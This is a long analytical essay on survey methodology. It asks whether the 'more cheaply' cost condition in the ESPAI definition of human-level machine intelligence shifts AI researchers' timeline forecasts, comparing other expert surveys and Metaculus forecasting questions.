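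The answers show little sign that respondents applied the cost condition. Surgeons usually earn several times as much as shop staff, so a surgical robot could cost far more than a robot salesperson and still be cheaper than the person it replaces. Yet in 2016 respondents expected salespeople to become automatable after 13.5 years and surgeons after 30. The occupations that respondents in 2023 expected to be among the last to become automatable also include many well-paid ones in computing, science, medicine and management. Respondents thinking mainly about whether machines could undercut wages would have been more likely to name badly paid jobs. They seem to have ranked jobs by difficulty, though they may have considered pay and decided that difficulty mattered more.

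The size of the gap is also a problem for an explanation based on wages. Suppose machines become capable of the last job 50 years before they become cheaper than the person who does it. If prices fell at the 2016 questionnaire's rate for hardware, a factor of 20 every ten years, they would fall by a factor of 3.2 million over those 50 years. A machine that ended up matching a $50,000 salary would then have cost $160 billion a year when it first became capable. If prices instead fell by a factor of 20 every twenty years, the starting cost would still be about $90 million a year. Robot bodies may become cheaper much more slowly, but many of the occupations that respondents named as among the last don't need one.

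Thinking about wages could still account for a few years of the gap. A survey could test this by randomly assigning respondents to one of four versions of the question, which would ask about either tasks or occupations, with or without "and more cheaply". The ESPAI already asks the two versions that include the phrase. If removing it moved the FAOL date earlier by much more than the HLMI date, that would be good evidence that naming jobs makes people think about pay.

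## What question testing and survey research show about reading definitions

The simplest way to find out whether people noticed the words "more cheaply" is to ask them what they thought the question meant. AI Impacts did some of this while preparing the survey but has published very little of their answers.

### Interviews and talking aloud

Grace and colleagues developed the 2016 questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers. According to Grace's later post for AI Impacts, test respondents worked through the questions out loud, explaining how they understood each one and how they would answer it. Survey researchers call this cognitive interviewing. It can reveal misreadings that can't be seen in the answer alone. For example, a respondent who writes "20 years" might explain that they are imagining a single, enormously expensive machine.

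AI researchers and students were also interviewed before the 2023 survey, but Grace and colleagues mention these interviews only in connection with new questions. AI Impacts likewise describes several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others as a way to refine the new questions. The HLMI definition dates from 2016, so the interviews may not have covered it.

The team's published accounts of the testing include no notes or transcripts, do not give the number of people interviewed, and never mention cost. The omission of cost is only weak evidence that interviewees had no trouble with the cost words. The team described what it had learned from testing only in its 2024 preprint, in the passage on why FAOL forecasts are so much later than HLMI forecasts. It had little reason to mention cost there, even if several interviewees had misread the cost words, because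 both definitions contain the same ones. The team's decision to keep the wording for later waves is also weak evidence, since it kept a known mistake in the answer boxes so that results would stay comparable.

Think-aloud interviews are also poorly suited to catching this error. A person who misunderstands a word often says something odd, which the interviewer can follow up. But a person who skips "and more cheaply" says nothing about price, and neither does a person who reads the words and decides that price won't matter. To tell them apart, the interviewer has to ask what the machine would cost, and should do so only after the person has given a date, because the question draws attention to price.

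With that follow-up, a few interviews would be enough to find a common problem. If 30 per cent of researchers overlook the cost condition, ten interviews have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 5 per cent do, the chance is 40 per cent.

### What people do with definitions

Schober and Conrad (1997), in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?*, tested how well people apply official concepts. They gave 43 people fictional scenarios and had professional interviewers telephone them with questions from US government surveys. Because the scenarios were invented, the researchers knew the right answers. Some scenarios fitted the official concepts easily, while others were harder to classify, such as the purchase of a floor lamp when the question was about household furniture, which officially excludes lamps.

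Nearly everyone answered correctly in the easy cases. In the awkward ones, people were right 28 per cent of the time when interviewers could only read out the question, and 87 per cent when interviewers could explain what it meant. The people in the lower-scoring group did not have the definition, whereas ESPAI respondents have it on the screen. The experiment is therefore more relevant to what the HLMI definition leaves out, such as whose wage the machine has to beat. Respondents cannot ask anyone about that, and probably make different assumptions.

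Survey respondents may not read a definition even when it is available. Conrad, Couper and colleagues (2006), in *Use and Non-use of Clarification Features in Web Surveys*, found that respondents rarely asked for definitions, and asked less often when it took more clicks. The ESPAI prints the definition directly above the question, so respondents don't have to ask for it, but they can still skim it.

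One reason people skim is what survey psychologist Jon Krosnick called "satisficing", which means giving an answer that seems good enough instead of working out the best one. In his 1991 account, people do this more when a question is hard and less when they are able and motivated. AI researchers are able, but the HLMI question is very hard, and AI Impacts (2022) tells respondents in the survey's introduction to "just give us your current best guesses". That is sensible advice for a forecast nobody can calculate, but it also lets respondents answer without working through each condition.

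Attention checks measure how often people miss an instruction. In *Instructional Manipulation Checks*, Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) hid an instruction in a block of text above a question, telling people to ignore the question. Of 213 university students, 46 per cent missed the instruction and answered the question. In *Attentive Turkers*, Hauser and Schwarz (2016) found that paid online workers passed such checks more often than students did, so payment and practice seem to help. The workers also reacted more strongly to a very small change in the text of another question.

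The ESPAI has no attention check, but its response timings are a partial substitute. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the software recorded when respondents first clicked, last clicked and submitted their answers in each block of questions. The HLMI definition and question total roughly 90 words, which take over 20 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. Somebody who submitted three answers after 15 seconds cannot have read everything carefully. A slow respondent might still have ignored part of the definition, so the timings could give only a lower bound on skimming.

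### When an added condition raises the answer

"Better and more cheaply" joins two requirements, and survey textbooks warn against asking about two things in one question. The warning usually concerns opinion questions such as "Are you satisfied with your pay and hours?", which has no good answer for someone who likes one and dislikes the other. The HLMI question doesn't have this problem, since a respondent can give a date by which both requirements will hold. But people often make mistakes when they estimate the probability of joined events.

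Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed this with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone, because they include it. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 per cent for both events and 0.14 per cent for the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

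AI researchers show a similar pattern in the ESPAI itself. In 2023 the team randomly gave respondents one of three questions about the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Grace and colleagues reported these answers:

| Cause or time limit in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
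| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, so the question about inability to control AI should not get a higher average probability than the question about AI advances. Its average was 3.2 percentage points higher. That difference is about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) calculated from the published spread of answers, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in who got which question. The 2022 averages, from much smaller groups, differed in the same direction, at 15.7 per cent for AI advances and 20.5 per cent for inability to control AI. The 100-year limit lowered the average by 1.8 points, as a restriction should, but left the median unchanged.

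This is the closest published evidence on how ESPAI respondents treat an extra condition. They reacted to a few changed words, which counts against the idea that they never read the details. But they seem to have taken "inability to control" as a suggestion of how things might go wrong, although logically it narrows the question. "More cheaply" could work in the same way. It might remind researchers how cheap it is to copy software, and so lead them to give earlier dates rather than later ones that allow time for prices to fall.

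### How far this carries over to AI researchers

Most of this research used students, online workers or members of the general public, and the questions often had known answers. ESPAI respondents are used to technical definitions, and in 2023 each was offered $50. They also think about the price of computing. When Grace and colleagues asked what had driven recent AI progress, respondents on average thought progress would have been reduced most if computing costs had fallen only half as far. But that question is about the cost of research, and someone can know a lot about chip prices without comparing a machine's cost with a surgeon's salary.

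The errors found during data cleaning give some idea of how careful these respondents were. In the 2023 questions about dates, 206 of 2,752 people, or 7.5 per cent, gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time. The probability cannot fall, because a machine that exists within 10 years also exists within 20. The team removed the 555 answers with this error, about 3 per cent of the total. It also removed answers from 67 people whose probabilities added up to 100, apparently because they had treated the three dates as alternatives.

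A small minority of researchers misread the format of questions about probability, which is part of their daily work. Their failure rate is far below the students' 46 per cent, but the two errors are hardly comparable. Falling probabilities look wrong, so the respondent may notice and correct them. Overlooking the cost condition produces three sensible numbers, so the team can't find and remove those answers. The rate of overlooking the cost condition could easily be several times 7.5 per cent, and neither the general research nor the ESPAI's own errors are enough to estimate it.

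### What respondents wrote

In 2016, after the HLMI question, the survey showed about one in ten respondents an optional box asking for comments on how they had interpreted the question. It showed another tenth a box asking which considerations had been important. The HLMI question received 259 answers that year, so only about 26 people would have seen each box. AI Impacts repeated both prompts in 2022.

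Neither the team's papers nor AI Impacts' pages on the surveys report what people wrote in these boxes about HLMI. The free-text answers that AI Impacts did sort and count for 2016 came from a question about misunderstandings behind people's worries over AI. Of 118 respondents, 74 described a misunderstanding, in categories that include being influenced by fiction and overestimating the state of the art. None of the categories is about cost, but the question gave respondents no reason to mention it.

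The team has used written comments to check how respondents understood a different question. Grace wrote in 2025 that some respondents had mentioned outcomes other than literal extinction, which suggested that some of the probability in the extinction answers was meant for those outcomes. Comments could be used in the same way to check how respondents understood the reference to price. AI Impacts has released anonymised data from 2022, and the journal paper points to a public archive with the data and questions. If the files include the comments, searching them for words such as "cheap", "cost", "price" and "wage" would take an afternoon.

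If such a search found a comment such as "I ignored cost" or "robots will stay too expensive", it would show how at least one person had read the definition. Finding no such comment would show much less, because people tend to comment on what puzzled them, and somebody who found the cost condition clear had no need to mention it. The numbers are also small. Even if all 26 people in 2016 had written something and none had mentioned cost, the share of all respondents who would have mentioned it could still be as high as 11 per cent.

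### The missing experiment

A split-ballot experiment would give much better evidence. A random half of the HLMI respondents would see the current definition, and the other half would see it without "and more cheaply". Everything else would stay the same, including the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Any difference between the halves beyond chance would come from those three words.

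AI Impacts ran a similar test in 2023, when it gave half the respondents to a question on AI safety research one additional example, about bias in AI. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, and the team combined them. Splitting the HLMI question would not interrupt the series of forecasts, because half of the 2023 sample is 857 people, more than the 461 whose answers produced the 2022 forecast.

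How small a difference could the experiment detect? Answers in years are very uneven, with many around 10 or 20 and a few in the hundreds, so it makes sense to compare their natural logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. Let σ be the standard deviation of the logged answers and *n* the number of people in each half. The smallest difference that the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is

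δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2/*n*)

With σ = 1.0 and *n* = 857, δ is 0.135. Since *e* to the power 0.135 is about 1.145, the experiment could detect a difference of roughly 15 per cent. The 2023 forecast under the present wording was 24 years, so the forecast without the cost words would have to be about 21 years or less for the experiment to detect the difference.

The result depends heavily on how much respondents disagree:

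| Standard deviation of logged answers | Detectable difference | Compared with 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10% | 26.4 years |
| 1.0 | 15% | 27.5 years |
| 1.5 | 23% | 29.4 years |

The team's papers do not give this standard deviation, but one of their significance tests allows a rough check. The test compares the 2022 and 2023 dates for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI in the fixed-probabilities framing, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers. These averages differ by 12.5 years, and the test statistic of 4.96 implies a standard error of about 2.5 years. The check assumes that the logged answers follow a bell curve, that the 2023 median is 20 years, that the test drops the usual fifth of answers at each end, and that half of the 2022 respondents had this framing. Under these assumptions, a standard deviation of 1.0 would produce a standard error of about 2.6 years, and 0.95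 would produce about 2.5. The assumed value of 1.0 therefore looks reasonable, though the standard deviation could be measured directly from the raw data.

The analysts would need to handle answers of "never" carefully, because the team records them as 100 million years. If even one respondent in a hundred gave that answer, the standard deviation would rise from 1.0 to about 1.8, and the detectable difference would rise to 28 per cent. Leaving out the extremes, as the published test does, avoids most of this increase. The analysts should also compare the wordings separately within each framing before combining the results, since the fixed-years framing gives much later dates.

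A clear difference would show that the cost words matter, and its direction would show whether they work as a restriction or as a suggestion. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. The average effect is *k* × *D*, where *k* is the share of respondents who apply the condition and *D* is the number of years it adds to their forecasts, and either number could be close to zero.

It would help to add a third version of the question that states the cost condition in its own sentence, such as "The machines must also cost less than the people they replace." If this version produced later dates while the other two matched, respondents had probably been overlooking the condition. If all three matched, cost probably makes little difference to the dates researchers have in mind. With 571 people per version, the smallest detectable difference would rise to about 18 per cent, or 24 years against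 28.3.

The survey should also ask respondents what cost they had assumed, on a new page that does not let them go back and change their dates. They could choose between "less than human workers", "about the same", "more" and "I did not think about cost". With 857 people, the share choosing the last answer would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Some people who never considered cost would no doubt say they had, because the question implies that they should have. Asking the same question of the group that never saw the cost words would help to correct for this. If 50 per cent of that group and 55 per cent of the group that saw them said they had assumed cheaper machines, the words would have changed few people's assumptions.

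Finally, respondents could give a second date for machines that do every task better at any price. The difference between their two dates would estimate *D*. Suppose 40 per cent of those who saw the present definition say they applied the cost condition, and their two dates differ by an average of eight years. The split ballot should then show an effect of about 3.2 years (0.4 × 8), close to the smallest it could reliably detect. An effect well below that would suggest that many of those who said they applied the condition had thought about cost only when they were asked.

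## Surveys that asked without the same cost condition

Nobody has run this experiment, but four surveys from 2012 to 2019 asked AI experts about human-level machines without mentioning cost. If ESPAI respondents allow time for machines to become cheaper than people, these surveys should produce earlier dates, other things being equal. The 2016 ESPAI team expected earlier dates from any less demanding definition. The four surveys allow a check, though they all differ from the ESPAI in more than the wording about cost.

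### What the four surveys asked

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". None of their four questions about AI mentions cost or wages. The answers date from November 2012 to May 2013, although a copy of the paper went online in 2025. Of 549 people invited, 170 responded, including 72 from conferences on artificial general intelligence and 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The median year for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2040.

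One expert objected to the definition because they could not say what a "typical human" is. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they should perhaps have specified "most", which could mean most professions or the professions that most working people do.

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) reused the same definition for a survey in January and February 2017. The respondents were 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news website. They answered seven questions about the automation of 70 occupations, then a final one about HLMI. Neither the definition nor the questions mentioned cost. The median date for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2061 for the AI experts and 2065 for the roboticists.

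In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in summer 2018 and asked when it would be feasible for AI systems to do a given percentage of the tasks people are currently paid to do, "at or above the level of a typical human". In one version of the question, many separate systems could divide the tasks, while in the other a single broadly capable system had to do them all. The paper describes the questions but doesn't print them in full, and its description includes no cost condition. Among 164 complete responses, the median time to a 50 per cent chance was 25 years for separate systems doing 90 per cent of tasks, and 50 years for 99 per cent.

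The survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* took place mainly in September and October 2019. For new respondents, Zhang and colleagues defined human-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can collectively do "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks) that are economically relevant" and do them "better than the median human paid to do that task". They specified in a note that the tasks were those in O\*NET, a database of what American jobs involve. The definition excludes tasks that law or culture reserves for humans, but sets no limit on cost. The combined forecast of 289 researchers was a 50 per cent chance by 2060. A smaller group, who had taken the 2016 ESPAI, got that survey's definition, which includes the cost condition.

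| Survey | Share of work | Human standard | Cost | Feasibility or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Feasibility, by explicit instruction |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | At least as good as a typical human | No condition | No instruction |
| Walsh | Most professions | At least as good as a typical human | No condition | No instruction |
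| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 50, 90 or 99% of paid tasks | At least as good as a typical human | None described | Feasibility |
| Zhang and colleagues, new respondents | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid to do the task | No condition | No instruction, but machines need only be "able" |

### Walsh's experts and the 2016 ESPAI

Walsh's survey took place about seven months after the 2016 ESPAI, which makes the two the closest in time. Walsh's definition is easier to meet because it covers most professions instead of every task, requires machines only to match a typical human, and sets no limit on their cost. If respondents are sensitive to any of these differences, Walsh's experts should give earlier dates.

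Surveys that asked without the same cost condition gave slightly later dates. In the paper on the 2016 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues compare their respondents' figure of 2057 with Walsh's figures of 2061 and 2065. The ESPAI respondents' combined forecast, however, was 2061, the same as the date from Walsh's AI experts.

Grace and colleagues described Walsh's question as "almost identical to ours" and took the similar dates as evidence that AI experts outside machine learning share the views of those within it. But in the supplement to the same paper, they expected the definition Walsh used, which Müller and Bostrom had used first, to produce earlier dates. It is hard to hold both positions. If respondents adjust their dates to the definition, Walsh's experts gave a later date for an easier target and must be more pessimistic than the ESPAI's respondents. The two groups agree only if the differences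 in wording, including the cost condition, hardly affect the answers.

There is some reason to think the groups agree. Walsh's AI experts had published at AAAI or IJCAI, and when the 2023 ESPAI included authors from both conferences, their views were similar to those of NeurIPS and ICML authors. The question format does not explain the lack of a difference either, because Walsh asked everyone for dates at fixed probabilities, which is the format that produces earlier dates in the ESPAI.

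The precision of Walsh's dates is misleading, however. Respondents could choose only 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" or "never", and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolation. Suppose 39 per cent of people choose 2050 or earlier and another 25 per cent choose 2075. The median is then

2050 + 25 × (50 − 39) / 25 = 2061

although nobody chose 2061. If people ticked the first date by which they expected a 50 per cent chance, the true median could be anywhere from 2050 to 2075. That is between 7 years earlier and 18 years later than 2057, so the ESPAI's cost condition could be adding a few years without any sign of it in this comparison.

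Walsh's respondents had also just considered 70 occupations, which may have made their dates later and hidden the effect of the easier definition. The ESPAI's FAOL question also follows a series of occupations, and this may be one reason its dates are so late. Walsh's question arguably resembles FAOL more than HLMI, since it is about professions. Walsh's date of 2061 is 77 years earlier than the 2016 FAOL date of 2138, as the prediction requires. But FAOL covers all occupations and Walsh's question covers only most of them, so that difference could explain the whole gap without the cost condition.

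Walsh's occupation questions also suggest how the experts understood "most". The median AI expert classed 33 of the 70 occupations, three short of a majority, as at risk of automation within two decades, or by about 2037. Yet the same group did not expect machines to be able to do "most human professions" until 2061. Being at risk of automation is a lower standard than matching a typical worker, and the definition can also mean that one computer must do all the professions. But 24 years is still a long time for three more occupations, so many respondents probably took "most human professions" to mean something close to human-level AI in general. If ESPAI respondents did the same with "every task better and more cheaply", both surveys collected dates for the same loose idea, and those dates should match.

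### Why the oldest surveys gave earlier dates

Surveys from before 2016 seem to fit the prediction much better. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list updated through January 2024, puts their median 50 per cent dates between 2035 and 2050. None of the definitions it quotes from those surveys has a cost condition. The first ESPAI, which had one, produced a date at least 11 years later than any of those dates.

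The older surveys also asked different people. The 2035 date comes from 37 interviews, about half of them with AGI researchers, which asked only about AI matching humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Another survey, with a median of 2040, asked 21 people at an AGI conference when AI would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. AI Impacts points out that people who choose to work on AGI are likely to be optimistic about it, and that people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. AGI researchers may also know the most about the subject, so their dates are not necessarily worse, but those dates are a poor comparison for a survey of machine-learning authors.

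Müller and Bostrom report separate medians for their four groups, which shows how much this matters:

| Group | Respondents | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 |

AI Impacts' list gives 2040 for the most-cited authors as well, but that is the median for all four groups together.

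The most-cited authors are the group most like the ESPAI's respondents. In 2013, they put HLMI 37 years away. In the 2016 ESPAI, the respondents who also gave dates for fixed probabilities had a median of 40 years. The difference is in the predicted direction, but three years is very little when one group has only 29 people.

Walsh's survey used Müller and Bostrom's definition four years later. Walsh thought that recent advances such as deep learning might have brought the expected date forward, but also that experts outside AGI would be more cautious. The AI experts in the survey gave a date of 2061, 11 years later than the most-cited authors gave in 2013 under the same definition. Whatever caused this shift could also have made the first ESPAI date later than those of the older surveys, even if the cost condition had no effect.

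Two even older surveys, neither of which mentioned cost, contradict the prediction. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 123 people estimated the earliest that machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "never". In a 2005 survey of 26 technology experts, the median date for machines equivalent to the human brain was 2085. However, neither survey asked for a 50 per cent date, and both described something closer to copying the mind or brain than to doing its work.

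### One survey with both definitions

Only Zhang and colleagues used definitions with and without the cost condition in the same survey. They gave the new definition, which omits the condition, to authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and the old one to 49 people whose answers they could match to the 2016 ESPAI, so they did not assign the definitions at random. To compare the years, they reanalysed the 2016 data with their own method of combining forecasts.

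| Respondents | 2016 forecast | 2019 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors, a new sample each time | 2058, with cost condition | 2060, without | 2 years later |
| The same 49 people | 2062, with cost condition | 2076, with cost condition | 14 years later |

The best evidence in these surveys that wording matters comes from 2019, when the people who saw the cost condition gave a date 16 years later than those who did not. The 49 had already given a date four years later than the full sample's in 2016, before the wording changed, and subtracting those four years leaves 12. If researchers in general had grown more cautious by the same amount as the 49, a new sample would have answered about 2072 under the old definition, and the easier definition would have made its answer 12 years earlier.

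The 49 people may not have really changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues found that the 14-year shift was not statistically significant, and it came from only one of the two question formats, whereas a general change of opinion should have appeared in both. The 27 people who gave dates for fixed probabilities had a median of 47 years in 2016 and 40 years in 2019, so they expected HLMI in about the same calendar year as before. Among the 22 who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22 to 10 per cent.

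The 2022 ESPAI is also evidence against a general change. It returned to the old definition, which included the cost condition, and surveyed a new sample of NeurIPS and ICML authors. Over six years, the combined forecasts from three samples of these authors were 2061 with the cost condition, 2060 without it, and 2060 with it again. The analysts did not all combine forecasts in the same way, but Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of method barely affected the 50 per cent year in the 2019 data.

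Chance alone could hide a modest effect. If the logarithms of people's answers have a standard deviation of about 1.0, as the later ESPAI data suggest, the margin of error for comparing the 259 answers from 2016 with the 289 from 2019 is

1.96 × 1.0 × √(1/259 + 1/289) ≈ 0.17

on the logarithmic scale. For a date about 41 years away, that is roughly seven years in either direction. The three samples are thus compatible with a cost condition that adds five years, but not easily with one that adds 15, unless another difference cancelled it out.

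New respondents in 2019 were not told to assume that science continues without major disruption, or to "think feasibility, not adoption". Either omission could have made their dates later and hidden the effect of dropping the cost condition. AI Impacts warns that so many changes make much of the 2019 data "not directly comparable" with its own surveys.

### Ninety per cent of the work or all of it

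The 2019 definition also left out up to a tenth of all tasks. A definition that requires "every task" is met only once the slowest tasks have been automated. The omitted tasks should be the slowest ones, so leaving them out should bring the date forward considerably.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues measured how much people think this matters. Their respondents saw three shares of human tasks in ascending order, and gave these median times to a 50 per cent chance:

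| Share of paid tasks | Separate systems | One broadly capable system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 years | 32.5 years |
| 99% | 50 years | 50 years |

For separate systems, the step from 90 to 99 per cent doubles the predicted time. Researchers clearly react to a stricter definition when they see it next to a looser one. In the 2019 survey and the ESPAI, each person saw only one definition, and the change from "every task" to "over 90 per cent" made no visible difference. A percentage is at least as noticeable as three words about cost, so it is less surprising that dropping "more cheaply" made no visible difference either.

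Another result in the same table goes against the prediction. A 99 per cent standard with no cost condition is easier to meet than the ESPAI's, yet respondents gave a date of 2068 for it, 7 to 11 years later than in the 2016 ESPAI. The sample should, if anything, have made the date earlier, because about a quarter of the complete responses came from a conference on human-level AI, whose attendees gave significantly earlier dates than the others. However, the respondents had just given shorter times for smaller shares of the work, and may have felt that 99 per cent had to come well after 90.

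### How large a cost effect could go unnoticed

Other comparisons show how far dates can move when the cost condition does not change:

| What differs | Dates for a 50% chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Walsh: AI experts and website readers | 2061 and 2039 | 22 years |
| Over 90% of tasks in the 2019 survey, and 90% by separate systems in the 2018 survey | 2060 and 2043 | 17 years |
| ESPAI: 2022 and 2023 waves | 2060 and 2047 | 13 years |
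| Müller and Bostrom: most-cited authors and AGI conferences | 2050 and 2040 | 10 years |

The 2018 and 2019 surveys are especially useful to compare because their definitions are so similar. Both cover about nine-tenths of paid work, allow machines to share it, compare them with an ordinary worker and leave out cost. The surveys were about a year apart, but their forecasts differ by 17 years. The question format probably explains some of the gap, since everyone in the 2018 survey gave dates for fixed probabilities, while the 2019 survey used both formats. In 2019 the fixed-probabilities format shortened forecasts by 57 per cent according to the paper, but its coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a reduction of about 43 per cent.

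Where respondents studied also affects a survey's date. In the 2016 ESPAI, people with first degrees from North America gave a date 44 years later than people with first degrees from Asia. If another survey had ten percentage points more of the first group and ten fewer of the second, its date could be about four years later for that reason alone. That is as large as the gap between the ESPAI's date of 2057 and the 2061 given by Walsh's AI experts, whose countries Walsh does not report.

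Let *C* be the years that the cost condition adds, *W* the years that the rest of the stricter wording adds, and *R* the effect of everything else, such as respondents, year and format. For the 2016 ESPAI and Walsh's AI experts,

2057 − 2061 = *C* + *W* + *R*

so *R* = −4 − *C* − *W*. If the cost condition adds five years and the rest of the wording nothing, *R* is −9, which is well within the range of the differences in the table. If cost adds ten years and the other wording 20, *R* is −34. Walsh's experts would then have to be so much more cautious, or so affected by the format and the 70 occupations, that they would have put the ESPAI's version of HLMI 34 years later than the ESPAI's own respondents did. That seems unlikely for authors from conferences whose members later gave the ESPAI such similar answers.

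Comparing surveys that differ in several ways usually reveals little about any one difference, but the ESPAI's stricter conditions on the share of work, the human standard and cost should all make its dates later. If together they add almost no delay, the cost condition alone probably adds little too, unless the researchers surveyed take "more cheaply" as a reason to expect machines sooner. They may have overlooked the cost condition, or expected machines to be cheap anyway.

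## How Metaculus and other public forecasting questions handle cost

Forecasting platforms, unlike survey designers, have to decide whether a forecast came true. They publish resolution criteria, the written rules for judging a question, which must make clear whether a very expensive machine counts. Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' forecasts, hosts the best-known questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its main questions set no limit on cost, so a machine that passes the listed tests counts however expensive it is to run.

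### What a machine must do on Metaculus

The easier of the two main questions asks for the date of the first "weakly general" AI. One system has to pass four tests, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

- a Turing test of the standard needed for the Loebner Silver Prize, a former award for chatbots
- a set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, with a score of at least 90 per cent
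- the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, at the level of the 75th percentile of students and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data
- the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which it must explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The harder question, on the first "general" AI, opened in August 2020. One system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which a person tries to expose the machine with specific questions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It must also assemble a model car from instructions written for people. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it must average 90 per cent, with at least 75 per cent in every subject. Finally, it must solve 90 per cent of the programming problems in the APPS set at the first attempt.

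A Metaculus user, Anthony (2016), posed the oldest of the three questions, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* Three expert interviewers set a two-hour exam for a machine and three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, all from leading universities. The interviewers choose questions that favour the students, and everyone may use the internet. The machine has to outscore at least two of the three students.

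| Question | Combined forecast | Middle half of the forecast | Date of forecast | Status then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | Mid- to late 2026 | Open |
| First general AI | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Mid- to late 2026 | Open |
| Human–machine parity before 2040 | 96% | Not applicable | November 2025 | Open |

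Between about 1,800 and 2,800 people have made forecasts on each question. The forecasts may have changed by December 2026, especially the one for parity, which is a year old.

A machine that costs $10 billion a year, the example AI Impacts uses, could satisfy all three sets of criteria. At about $1.14 million an hour, running it for the two-hour parity exam would cost roughly $2.3 million. A large AI company could easily pay that for one famous result, but no employer would pay it for two hours of a graduate student's work, so the machine would fail the HLMI definition on price alone.

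The time limits exclude some slow machines. A system that needs a week to write each reply can't hold a two-hour conversation, so these forecasting questions are stricter about speed than the HLMI definition, which doesn't mention it.

### Limits on training cost

Some forecasting questions include a price, but for training the machine rather than running it. The criteria of *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?* allow at most $100,000, in 2025 dollars, for the hardware and electricity used in training. Staff costs and earlier experimental runs don't count towards the limit. Individuals must be able to buy the hardware, and the developer may not rent cloud computing. The question's purpose is to forecast whether small groups could build AGI despite government controls on the supply of chips.

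A limit on training cost can give the opposite answer to a limit on running cost:

| Machine | HLMI cost condition | Cheap-hardware question |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to train, $1 an hour to run | Meets it in most countries, if development costs don't count | Fails |
| $90,000 to train, $1,000 an hour to run | Fails for almost all work | Meets it |

An AGI that was very cheap to train would probably also be cheap to run, because hardware that can train a model can usually run it too. Spread over three years of continuous use, $100,000 of hardware costs about $3.80 an hour, plus electricity. An AGI that worked at human speed on that hardware would be cheaper than most workers in rich countries. However, an AGI that is cheap to run could still have cost billions to train.

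The Metaculus question, written by the user Haiku (2025), had attracted only 13 forecasters by November 2025, and their combined forecast was 5 per cent. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, a market with the same criteria stood at 54 per cent with ten traders. Another Manifold market, *I am an AI safety researcher with a background in machine learning*, gave its creator a 20 per cent chance of being able to train an AGI for under $10,000 by 2030. The Metaculus question allows anyone to do it, with ten times the money and ten more years, so its forecast should be higher than 20 per cent unless the two questions define AGI very differently. With so few forecasters, these forecasts are weak evidence of what AGI will cost.

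### Why a demonstration is easier to judge

The best reason for leaving out running costs is that it makes a question easier to resolve. Metaculus administrators can read the report of a Turing test, check its rules and see whether the machine passed. To resolve a question on HLMI as the ESPAI defines it, they would have to compare the price and quality of a machine's work with a person's at every task.

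Suppose the people resolving a question made only 10,000 comparisons, covering 1,000 tasks in each of ten countries. Even if they judged 99.9 per cent of them correctly, they should expect about ten mistakes, and a single mistake can reverse the result if the question requires "every task". They would also need to choose a wage for each country and decide whether to count development costs. The machine's cost is also hard to establish, because a company may sell access for less than it costs to provide, or never disclose what its demonstration cost.

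Surveys don't have this problem. Nobody pays or scores ESPAI respondents according to when HLMI arrives, so AI Impacts can ask about the event it cares about even though nobody could verify its exact date.

But a price limit can be easy to judge when it is a fixed sum, as in the cheap-hardware question. Metaculus could require a machine to pass its two-hour test using no more than $200 of computing at public prices. This would exclude the $10 billion machine without a survey of the world's wages. A pass would show only that machines had become cheap at one test, not that they had become cheaper at all work. The practical argument therefore supports leaving out a comparison with wages across the whole economy, but it is a much weaker reason to leave out cost conditions altogether.

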